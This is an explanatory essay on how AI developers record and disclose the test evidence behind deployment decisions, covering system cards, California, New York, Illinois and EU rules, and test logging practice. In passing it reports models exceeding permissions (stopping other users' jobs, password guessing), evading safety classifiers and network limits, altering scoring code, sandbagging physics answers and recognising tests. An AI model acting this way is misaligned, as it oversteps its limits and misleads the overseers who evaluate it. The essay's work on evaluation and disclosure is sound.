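# Records and disclosures for the evidence behind AI deployment decisions

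## What evidence a deployment decision rests on, and who needs to see it

A deployment decision is an AI developer's choice to use a model inside the company, release it, restrict it or withhold it. Developers base these decisions on tests, observation and staff judgment, mostly their own work, and usually publish some account of their reasons. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic released the language model Claude Opus 5 and rated its overall alignment risk (roughly, the chance of serious harm from a model acting against the intentions of the people who run it) as "very low". To check that rating, a reader would need to know which version of the model Anthropic tested, how demanding the tests were, what went wrong along the way, what the staff who worked with the model noticed, and who weighed this evidence. Much of this information appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude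 Opus 5, a document of almost 200 pages, but some does not, and the reader has to take Anthropic's word for some of what does appear.

### The decisions

The public sees the decision to release a model, but by then the developer has usually made several others, including whether to continue training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached external systems during the company's internal cyber testing.

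Another deployment decision is whether to let employees use the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, gives an unusually frank account of this step. Anthropic had allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as a version looked ready on the tests it ran during training, but it held this model back from its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The model passed, and employees began using it on 24 February. Anthropic then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job and it stopped similar jobs belonging to every user. Anthropic writes that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them internally, partly because its automated tests imitated long sessions on networked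 computers poorly. Anyone who looked only at public releases would miss this decision, even though it exposed the company's own systems. OpenAI applies the risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

A developer can also release a model to only a few users. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic notes in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this restriction, so a reader who checked the model against the policy's thresholds would not find the reason for the decision. Two months later, Anthropic (2026) released a single new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.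 Anyone asking whether a model is safe to release therefore needs to specify the configuration, the safeguards and the intended users.

### The evidence behind them

Most of the published evidence comes from tests, a term that covers some rather different activities. Evaluators give a model questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains, and developers repeatedly test and fix the model before deciding whether to release it.

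A capability test measures what a model can do. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5's biology skills with an RNA sequence design exercise that 57 human specialists had also attempted. Testers want the model's best performance, so they often remove its safeguards and report the highest score across several saved versions. When the task is dangerous, a high score means the developer needs protections. Testers try to break those protections in separate tests, by looking for wordings that get past the model's refusals or planting malicious instructions in material the model will read. Alignment tests examine how the model chooses to behave when it could lie, cheat or exceed its permissions. A particular weakness of these tests is that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be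 in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural suite.

Developers also interview their models. In automated interviews, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5 about its circumstances, and the most common concern in its answers was whether its self-reports were reliable at all. Anthropic reports these interviews under model welfare and does not cite them in its update on alignment risk. That seems right for statements of this kind, but a developer could easily give an interview more weight, and readers should be able to tell when one has.

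Developers also gather evidence by monitoring internal use of a model and surveying their staff. Monitoring caught Claude Opus 5 trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In one case, an intermediate version, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Of the 18 people Anthropic surveyed about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it published the initial answers without doing so.

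Finally, a deployment decision requires someone's judgment. Anthropic's main reason for concluding that Mythos Preview could not automate its research was a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than a test or the survey. This executive, who makes the final determination under the policy, drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic concedes that the basis of this judgment is "inherently difficult" to make legible.

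As models exceed what tests can measure, deployment decisions come to depend on the evidence that is hardest to write down. Claude Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the automated research tasks that Anthropic had once used to rule out dangerous ability, so the company no longer relies on them. The most significant factor in its conclusion was that its staff had used the model every day and did not find it close to replacing them. Even where tests are still informative, they are only part of the evidence. OpenAI described its published evaluations in May 2025 as "one part of our decision-making", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

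### The documents

People outside the testing team get the evidence from several kinds of document, whose names developers use loosely. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) distinguishes them by subject. A model card gives one trained model's version, intended uses, measured performance and known limits. A system card covers the whole product, which may combine several models with filters, tools and monitoring. An evaluation report describes the method, results and uncertainty of a particular test.

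The system card has become the main public document for a new frontier model, and it often serves all of these purposes at once, which can mislead readers. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the product was a set of models with a router that chose among them, but the main evaluations in the system card covered only some of those models. A reader could mistake those scores for an evaluation of the whole product.

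Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release to describe the new model and how it changes the company's view of the risk. It also publishes periodic risk reports, each covering all of its models and its protections against misuse and misbehaviour. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic examined the ways a model might cause a catastrophe, including by sabotaging research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments.

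*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces it to safety-critical industries. The developer states a top-level claim, breaks it into smaller claims and ties each to evidence. A critic can then see how the claims depend on the evidence and on each other. If a test turns out to be faulty, she can trace which higher-level claims are weakened.

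The developer writes, or can write, all of these documents. In an outside review, someone else examines the developer's evidence or reasoning. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### Keeping a record and disclosing it

METR's review also shows why it helps to distinguish recording evidence from disclosing it. A record is what someone writes down or stores when the evidence is produced, whoever later sees it. Disclosure means passing that record, or a summary of it, to someone outside the team that made it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic showed the reviewers an internal review of the risk report, some results from its monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions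 from a staff survey, with details of the follow-up. METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version. METR could therefore assess evidence that the public could not, and Anthropic's staff presumably had access to still more.

A developer may have good reasons for such layers. Details of a biological test could help someone build a weapon, and Anthropic says that it publishes only limited amounts about its internal measures of research speed "for competitive reasons". Even if a particular reason is doubtful, a later decision to disclose can undo the restriction, but if nobody saved the transcript of an interview, no regulator can order the company to produce it. A developer should therefore settle what to record before it thinks about who will read it. Silence in a public document is also ambiguous, because the developer may have withheld a finding or never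 run the test. The AI Research Center suggests that developers name the category of information withheld, give the reason and say who may see it, so that readers can tell the difference.

How much evidence each audience needs depends on what it has to do. The executives making the decision need the most, including the doubts, and they need it beforehand. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, collect internal comments and pass the materials to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board should be able to see what the executives knew and whether they followed the company's own rules, but it does not have to repeat the work. Outside evaluators need raw material, including transcripts, settings and the model itself. A few now work inside developers with access close to an employee's. Regulators need enough to establish whether a company has met its legal duties, such as those under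 California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written compliance frameworks for these laws. Courts usually see the evidence last, perhaps years after the event and after someone has suffered harm. They need to know who made each record, when, and whether anyone has altered it since.

The public gets the least evidence and has the widest range of uses for it. Customers, for instance, may want to choose between models. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that this is difficult because developers often test different things, and run even the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings. The public can reasonably ask for a summary that accurately reflects the fuller record and discloses its gaps.

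### Three questions for any standard

A standard for deployment evidence has to address whether the record is complete, whether someone else can check it, and whether it supports the claim the developer bases on it. A good answer to one of these questions does not replace an answer to the others.

Completeness is the hardest quality of the evidence to judge from outside. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that no outsider can currently confirm that the system a developer tested is the one people are using, or that a transcript is complete. For example, Anthropic ran its AI research tests for Claude Opus 5 on an earlier version, which it judged representative of the final model. Anthropic disclosed this, but readers have to take its judgment on trust.

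Checking a result requires details of how developers reached it, and NPR reports that system cards can provide few of them. A score of 82 percent, to borrow an example from the AI Research Center, is of little use without the model version, the version of the questions, the prompts, the scoring method and the exclusions. With those details, a reader can rerun the test or at least identify where they would have done it differently.

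Yet a developer can record everything, open it all to inspection and still claim too much. METR made this complaint about the staff survey in the February risk report. It thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, given the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic had framed them, and METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's assessment of biological risk is another example. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the stronger Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, but Anthropic concluded that it was less capable overall, partly because of a protein design trial. Mythos 5 had one attempt and delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 had two attempts, at different effort settings, and delivered 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other. Anthropic describes the trial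 openly and admits that it was small. The result may well reflect a real difference, and Anthropic had noticed similar weaknesses elsewhere, but three attempts are weak grounds for trusting its impression over the test scores.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a candidate model that carries out tasks on a computer. It has set a release limit of 1 unauthorised action in 100 runs, where an unauthorised action is any step the model had no permission to take. Its evaluators make 200 runs and see 3 such actions. A member of staff also interviews the model in private, and one evaluator disagrees with her colleagues about what the results show. Whether 3 in 200 is compatible with the limit is partly a matter of arithmetic, but anyone doing the calculation should first ask whether the evaluators discarded any runs, who decided what counted as unauthorised, and whether they tested the version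 that the developer means to release. They should also ask for the interview transcript and find out whether the executive who signs the decision heard the evaluator's objection.

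## What laws, codes and company policies already require

Most of the developer's legal duties in the hypothetical case would come from three American states and the European Union. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will phase its law in over 2027 and 2028. The state laws share much of their wording and mostly require summaries of a developer's own risk assessments. European rules require developers to disclose more of the underlying evidence, though most of it goes to a regulator in confidence. Companies also follow their own policies, which they can change.

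### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the act's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these companies must publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The act defines this as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful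 human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the company took under its framework. A system card that includes this information is enough. The framework must describe the company's approach to outside assessment, but the act does not require an outside evaluator for any particular model, so a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that it used none.

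In the hypothetical case, the test for unauthorised actions would fall under these rules if the developer used it to assess whether the model might evade control. A sentence or two about the test and its result would probably satisfy the reporting duty. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could break this rule by reporting that the test found no unauthorised actions when its evaluators had seen 3 in 200 runs. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A court assessing that defence would want to know what the staff knew when they wrote the summary, and SB 53 does not require the developer to keep the transcripts or notes that would show it.

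The act's one retention rule for developers covers only information they redact from documents they publish. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then keep the unredacted information for five years, and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. The rule doesn't apply to details that were never in the document, so a company that writes a vague report from the start doesn't have to keep the the details it left out.

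SB 53's transparency report mostly leaves out decisions about internal use, because the law counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party. Large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, late changes to the bill removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. California officials would therefore learn about Anthropic's decision to let its staff use Mythos Preview after a 24-hour check, if at all, from a few confidential paragraphs some weeks later.

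Incident reports do not cover much of what goes wrong in testing either. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers death or injury resulting from a stolen model or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The 3 unauthorised actions in the hypothetical case would probably not qualify. Anthropic probably would not have had to report that Mythos Preview stopped other users' evaluation jobs.

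Only the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, and only large developers are liable. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which the legislature cut from $10 million. For a company exactly at the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Lawmakers also dropped a draft requirement for annual third-party audits. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

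### New York's repealed duty to keep test records

New York's legislature went further at first. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind their assessments in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The requirement would have applied to much internal use as well, because the original act counted using a model as deployment, with exceptions for activities such as training and evaluation.

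Amendments removed this duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the original article with a new one, much of it taken from California. The new article has no rule about replicable tests. Developers must keep only the information they redact from published documents, for five years, as in California. The amendments also removed the attorney general's right to see a developer's safety protocol on request, which had allowed redactions only where federal law required them.

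Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This poorly describes the clause on test records, which told developers what to write down, how much detail to include and how long to keep it. The objection may be fair to other parts of the bill, such as its ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A better argument for the change is that developers now face nearly the same rules in New York and California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that the final version also adopts California's definition of the models it covers.

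The repealed clause required developers to record tests only "as and when reasonably possible", and the detail it required was about the test procedure. In the hypothetical case, the developer would have had to record the task instructions, the model's permissions, the settings, the scoring rules and the result. An outsider could then have repeated the 200 runs to see whether the model misbehaved about as often. But the clause did not clearly require the developer to keep the original transcripts, so the outsider might have had no way to find a fourth unauthorised action that the evaluators had missed.

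New York kept some differences from California. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could use this power to ask for fuller accounts of testing. It is less certain whether the office could make developers keep records that they never report or publish, since the legislature has just removed a duty of that kind.

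### Illinois and the rules for auditors

Illinois adopted the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. Its SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, became law in early July 2026. It requires large developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) calls this requirement the first of its kind. The audits and the duty to have a framework both begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

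Law firms disagree about whether the three state laws form a de facto national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine sees it, or an emerging patchwork, as Levi and colleagues describe it. For evidence, the first description seems closer, apart from the Illinois audit. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on access, reporting, retention and publication for the audits, and an exemption of certain information from the state's freedom of information law. Illinois also has its own recipients for confidential material. Developers will send internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency and report incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

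How deep a compliance audit goes will depend partly on what the developer has promised, so the audit can be easier for a company that has committed itself to less. If the developer in the hypothetical case wrote its release limit into its framework, an auditor would have to ask how the company counted unauthorised actions and why it released the model despite the 3 it saw. The auditor could hardly answer those questions without looking at test records. If the framework promised only "appropriate testing", the auditor might accept proof that some testing took place.

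California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, governs people who audit the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. From 2029 they must register with the state and, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), tell the company they audit about any matters they did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access available to them. They must keep their reports and the documentation supporting their results for at least 10 years. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's own standards. The 10-year requirement is the most useful retention rule in any of the state laws, but it applies to auditors and does not require them to publish anything. The law may also not cover most outside evaluators, because an organisation that tests whether a model can design a pathogen, for example, is examining the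 model rather than auditing a company's compliance controls.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to describe their protocols in enough detail for a third party to assess whether they followed recognised standards. The final version requires auditors to cite the standards they apply and give the basis for any claims about accuracy. As in New York, lawmakers removed the requirement that would have let an outsider check the method.

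California's other new law, SB 813, sets up a system for recognising "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The state must publish its criteria by January 2028. It must also develop procedures for suspending organisations that, among other failings, do not maintain adequate documentation. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire these organisations. If someone later sues over harm from a model, an audit done to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers a reason to commission audits and claimants a reason to ask how the auditor reached its conclusions.

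### The European Union's model reports

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can show compliance by following the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that declines must still satisfy the Act by other means.

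Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a model report, normally by the time they put the model on the European market. In it they justify the decision to proceed, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how they ran and scored each evaluation and how they elicited the model's best performance. They also include available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why none took part. Unlike any state law, the code also requires at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories must add any transcripts that materially shaped their view of the risk, and supply more random samples if the AI Office asks.

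If the 3 unauthorised actions in the hypothetical test happened in separate runs, a random sample of five of the 200 runs would include at least one of them only about 7 percent of the time. The rule about influential transcripts ought to cover those runs, since they led the evaluators to doubt the release, but it depends on the developer's account of what mattered. The right to ask for more samples is probably the stronger safeguard.

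Signatories keep the detailed documentation of their evaluations and safeguards for at least 10 years after the model reaches the market. They publish only a summarised report, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information or details whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself.

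The table compares the legal duties.

| Rule | Who is bound | What they record or report | How long they keep it | Who receives it | What they may withhold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports | Redacted information: 5 years | Public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal-use summaries | Trade secrets, security and public safety details, legally protected information | $1 million per violation |
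| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds as California | Much the same, plus an ownership statement every two years | Redacted information: 5 years | Public; new office in the Department of Financial Services | Same grounds as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly large frontier developers | Similar reports, plus an annual audit | Separate retention rules for audits | Public; emergency management agency; attorney general for incidents | Certain information exempt from freedom of information requests | Civil penalties; no private lawsuits |
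| California AB 1405 | Auditors of AI compliance controls | Signed report with results, limits and gaps in evidence | At least 10 years | The audited company | Trade secrets in the procedures they file with the state | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that seek state recognition | Annual report on methods, funding and governance | Redacted information: 5 years | State agency and legislature | Same grounds as SB 53 | Loss of recognition |
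| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk; signatories for the code's details | Model report with reasons, results and sample outputs | At least 10 years | AI Office; public summary where necessary | From the public: commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Congress could override the state laws in the table, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California and New York can also each designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's own. Developers may then follow the federal standard instead, though New York would still require copies of the reports.

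### Company policies and the White House Accord

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy predates all these laws. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, relies on periodic risk reports and published safety roadmaps. It also weakened an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer do so if it had no significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

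State law now makes it harder to make some of these changes quietly. In California, and from January in New York, a large developer that materially changes the framework the law requires must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks that framework. But if a promise appears only in a company's voluntary policy, and not in that framework, breaking it may not carry a penalty unless the company has made a misleading statement about it.

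OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) deals more directly with internal records. Staff report on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and advises the company's leaders. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports and the group's reasoning. For major deployments, it also commits to publishing the scope of its tests and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions or summaries where needed to protect safety or intellectual property. Such a policy would preserve an evaluator's objection if it reached the advisory group, but offers less assurance if her manager left the objection out of the report.

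On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so it does not legally require signatories to hire an auditor. The White House had not yet published its framework for testing models, so auditors had no federal standard to apply.

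### Safety claims as consumer and investor disclosures

A developer can face legal trouble over a safety claim even if no AI law required the claim. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and would probably affect their choices. If the developer in the hypothetical case advertised its model as reliably staying within its permissions, it might have to explain the 3 actions its evaluators saw.

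The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand internal documents during an investigation, before it accuses anyone of wrongdoing. These can include test logs and staff messages that a developer never planned to show a regulator. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

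Investors have separate protections. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable if its registration statement, the document it files with the securities regulator, contains a false statement of material fact or an omission that makes it misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Anthropic has filed for a share offering, so safety claims that once appeared only in system cards may also reach investors, who can sue if the registration statement is misleading.

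Many of these claims are opinions, such as Anthropic's "very low" risk rating for Claude Opus 5. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honestly held opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company leaves out material facts about how it formed that opinion. For instance, an investor may reasonably assume that a company made a proper inquiry before expressing confidence. If a developer included a "very low" rating in its registration statement without mentioning that the evaluators closest to the test disagreed, a court might have to decide whether that omission mattered. The general ban on securities fraud can also cover statements outside registration statements, such as those in a system card, if the company knew they were misleading or recklessly ignored that they were.

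### Transcripts, interviews and notes

The European code is the only one of these rules that routinely gives a regulator original test transcripts, and it initially requires only a few. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require summaries. Illinois auditors may need transcripts to check a specific promise, and an FTC investigator or a claimant's lawyer can demand any that the developer still has.

These rules cover model interviews even less. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act mentions them. Under the European code, a signatory would have to supply samples from an interview if the interview counted as a relevant model evaluation. A developer that reported its interviews under model welfare, as Anthropic does, could reasonably argue that they fall outside the rule. The private interview in the hypothetical case might not appear in any report.

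AB 1405 will require registered outside auditors to keep the documentation behind their results, which could include working notes. No state law described here gives in-house evaluators' notes the same protection. The European code calls for signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but a company could record a decision without recording who opposed it.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and share reports made through it with officers and directors every quarter. Legislators removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The dissenting evaluator in the hypothetical case is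 an employee, so she might qualify, but she would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the act or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act probably does not protect her if she only thinks that 200 runs were too few to justify the release. Her employer could also delete her notes, unless an investigation, a lawsuit or some other law already required it to keep them.

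## Recording a test so that someone else can check it

Most of these laws require only summaries, so developers largely decide how to record the tests behind those summaries. One starting point is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It is written for outside evaluators who run automated tests of what a model can do. It does not cover tests of how a model tends to behave, such as the test for unauthorised actions in the hypothetical case, but the main steps are much the same for both kinds of test.

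### Before the first run

Evaluators should first write down the question they want to answer and the result that would change the decision. In preregistration, which the Network considers best practice, they also draft the report and get the plan approved before they set up the model for testing. People who already know a score can usually find a reason to set the threshold above or below it, and a dated plan makes that harder.

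The limit in the hypothetical case, 1 unauthorised action in 100 runs, leaves three questions open. The developer has to decide whether a run with two unauthorised actions counts once or twice, and whether an attempt counts if other software blocked it. It also has to decide whether the model passes when the observed rate is at most 1%, or only when the evaluators can show with some confidence that the true rate is that low. The second rule is much harder to meet, and 200 runs are too few to meet it.

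The evaluators then fix the conditions, starting with the checkpoint, which is the saved version of the model that they will test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that a later checkpoint, which Anthropic supplied to its partners, completed it in 6 of 10. A report that gave the first figure without naming the checkpoint could mislead those partners about the model they had.

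The record should also include the computing budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt. The model was still improving near that limit, and AISI expects that it would do better with more. The 3 successes in 10 therefore apply only to that budget, and an attacker with a larger one might get further.

Prompts and tools can matter just as much. Evaluators who want a model's best performance try different instructions and settings, and they should record the ones they discard as well as the ones they keep. They should also use different questions for this tuning than for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls using the same questions for both one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 questions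 for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final test. The record should also name the company that hosts the model, since hosts may run the same model in a compressed form or limit how much text it can take in at once.

Finally, the evaluators should state which safeguards were on. Many tests count a blocked answer or a refusal as a failure, which makes the model look less capable than it is. In June 2026, Anthropic faced a complaint that undisclosed filters on Claude Fable 5 left evaluators unable to tell whether the model couldn't answer or a filter had blocked it. This is serious in a test for dangerous skills, because a user who gets past the filter would have access to the skill the test missed. Developers can help evaluators distinguish inability from blocking by supplying more than one version of the model. OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final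 checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, presumably with fewer safeguards.

### Keeping the transcripts

Evaluators should keep the full transcript of every run, including the uneventful ones. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides such a log into three parts. The inputs are everything the model received before it acted, such as the task, its tools and any standing instructions. The execution includes each step the model took, the responses and error messages it received, and its reasoning where available. The outputs include the model's final answer, as well as the grader's instructions and decision, because graders also make mistakes.

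A score leaves out most of what happened in a test. One coding agent may fail because of a small syntax error and another because it deleted a whole branch of the project, and both get zero. Scores can also be too high or too low. Agents have raised their scores by finding answers online or altering the code that scored them. A scoring bug in one set of software tasks led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs of a test in which models act as an airline's customer service agent, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the test to understate by nearly half how often leading agents could succeed on all five attempts at a task.

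A single run can take thousands of steps, so nobody has time to read all the logs. Evaluators can use another model to search them, provided that they check a sample of its findings by hand. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for this, with code. Whether the search should favour false alarms or misses depends on its purpose. For rare and serious events, it should favour false alarms, because each takes only a few minutes to check, whereas a miss can change the result. If the evaluators in the hypothetical case had overlooked a fourth unauthorised action, the true rate would be 2% of runs, not 1.5%.

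Each log also needs a label with the model version, the settings, the exact version of the test code and the purpose of the run. If developers don't attach the label at the time of the run, they could later describe a disappointing final run as a debugging run and leave it out. Developers should also store logs so that no one can alter or delete them without leaving a trace.

### Evaluation awareness

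The record should also note any sign that the model recognised the test, because recognition can distort the result in either direction. The model has a reason to behave better than usual in a test of conduct, and it may deliberately do worse in a test of ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some incorrectly. An evaluator who saw only the wrong answers would have concluded that the model was weak at physics.

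Awareness of being tested seems to be common in recent models. Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview, about 29% of transcripts, is high enough to affect an overall result. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol but did not quantify it. Such figures probably understate the problem, because the easiest cases to count are those in which a model states its suspicion, and nobody can yet reliably measure the rest.

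The most useful record marks each run separately for signs of awareness. If the evaluators report only the total, nobody else can compare the runs that showed awareness with those that did not. Suppose that 58 of the 200 runs in the hypothetical case, also 29%, showed such signs, and that all 3 unauthorised actions came from the other 142. The rate in those 142 runs would be about 2.1%, which is over twice the limit and arguably a better guide to how the model would behave with real users. The comparison would be rough, because the model may have been aware in some of those runs without expressing it, and the tasks that made it suspicious may differ in other ways from the rest.

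### Excluded runs

Evaluators have good reasons to discard some runs, such as when a server crashes or a tool that the task requires is missing. For each discarded run, they should keep the transcript and log what went wrong, who decided to exclude it and when, and whether that person had already seen the result.

In the hypothetical case, whether the model appears to pass depends on the exclusions recorded in this log. With 3 unauthorised actions in 200 runs, the observed rate is 1.5%, which exceeds the 1% limit. If the evaluators attribute two of the three actions to errors in the test environment and drop those runs, the rate falls to one in 198, or 0.5%, and the model passes even though it hasn't changed. A board member who reads only "0.5% in 198 runs" cannot tell that the result depended on two exclusions.

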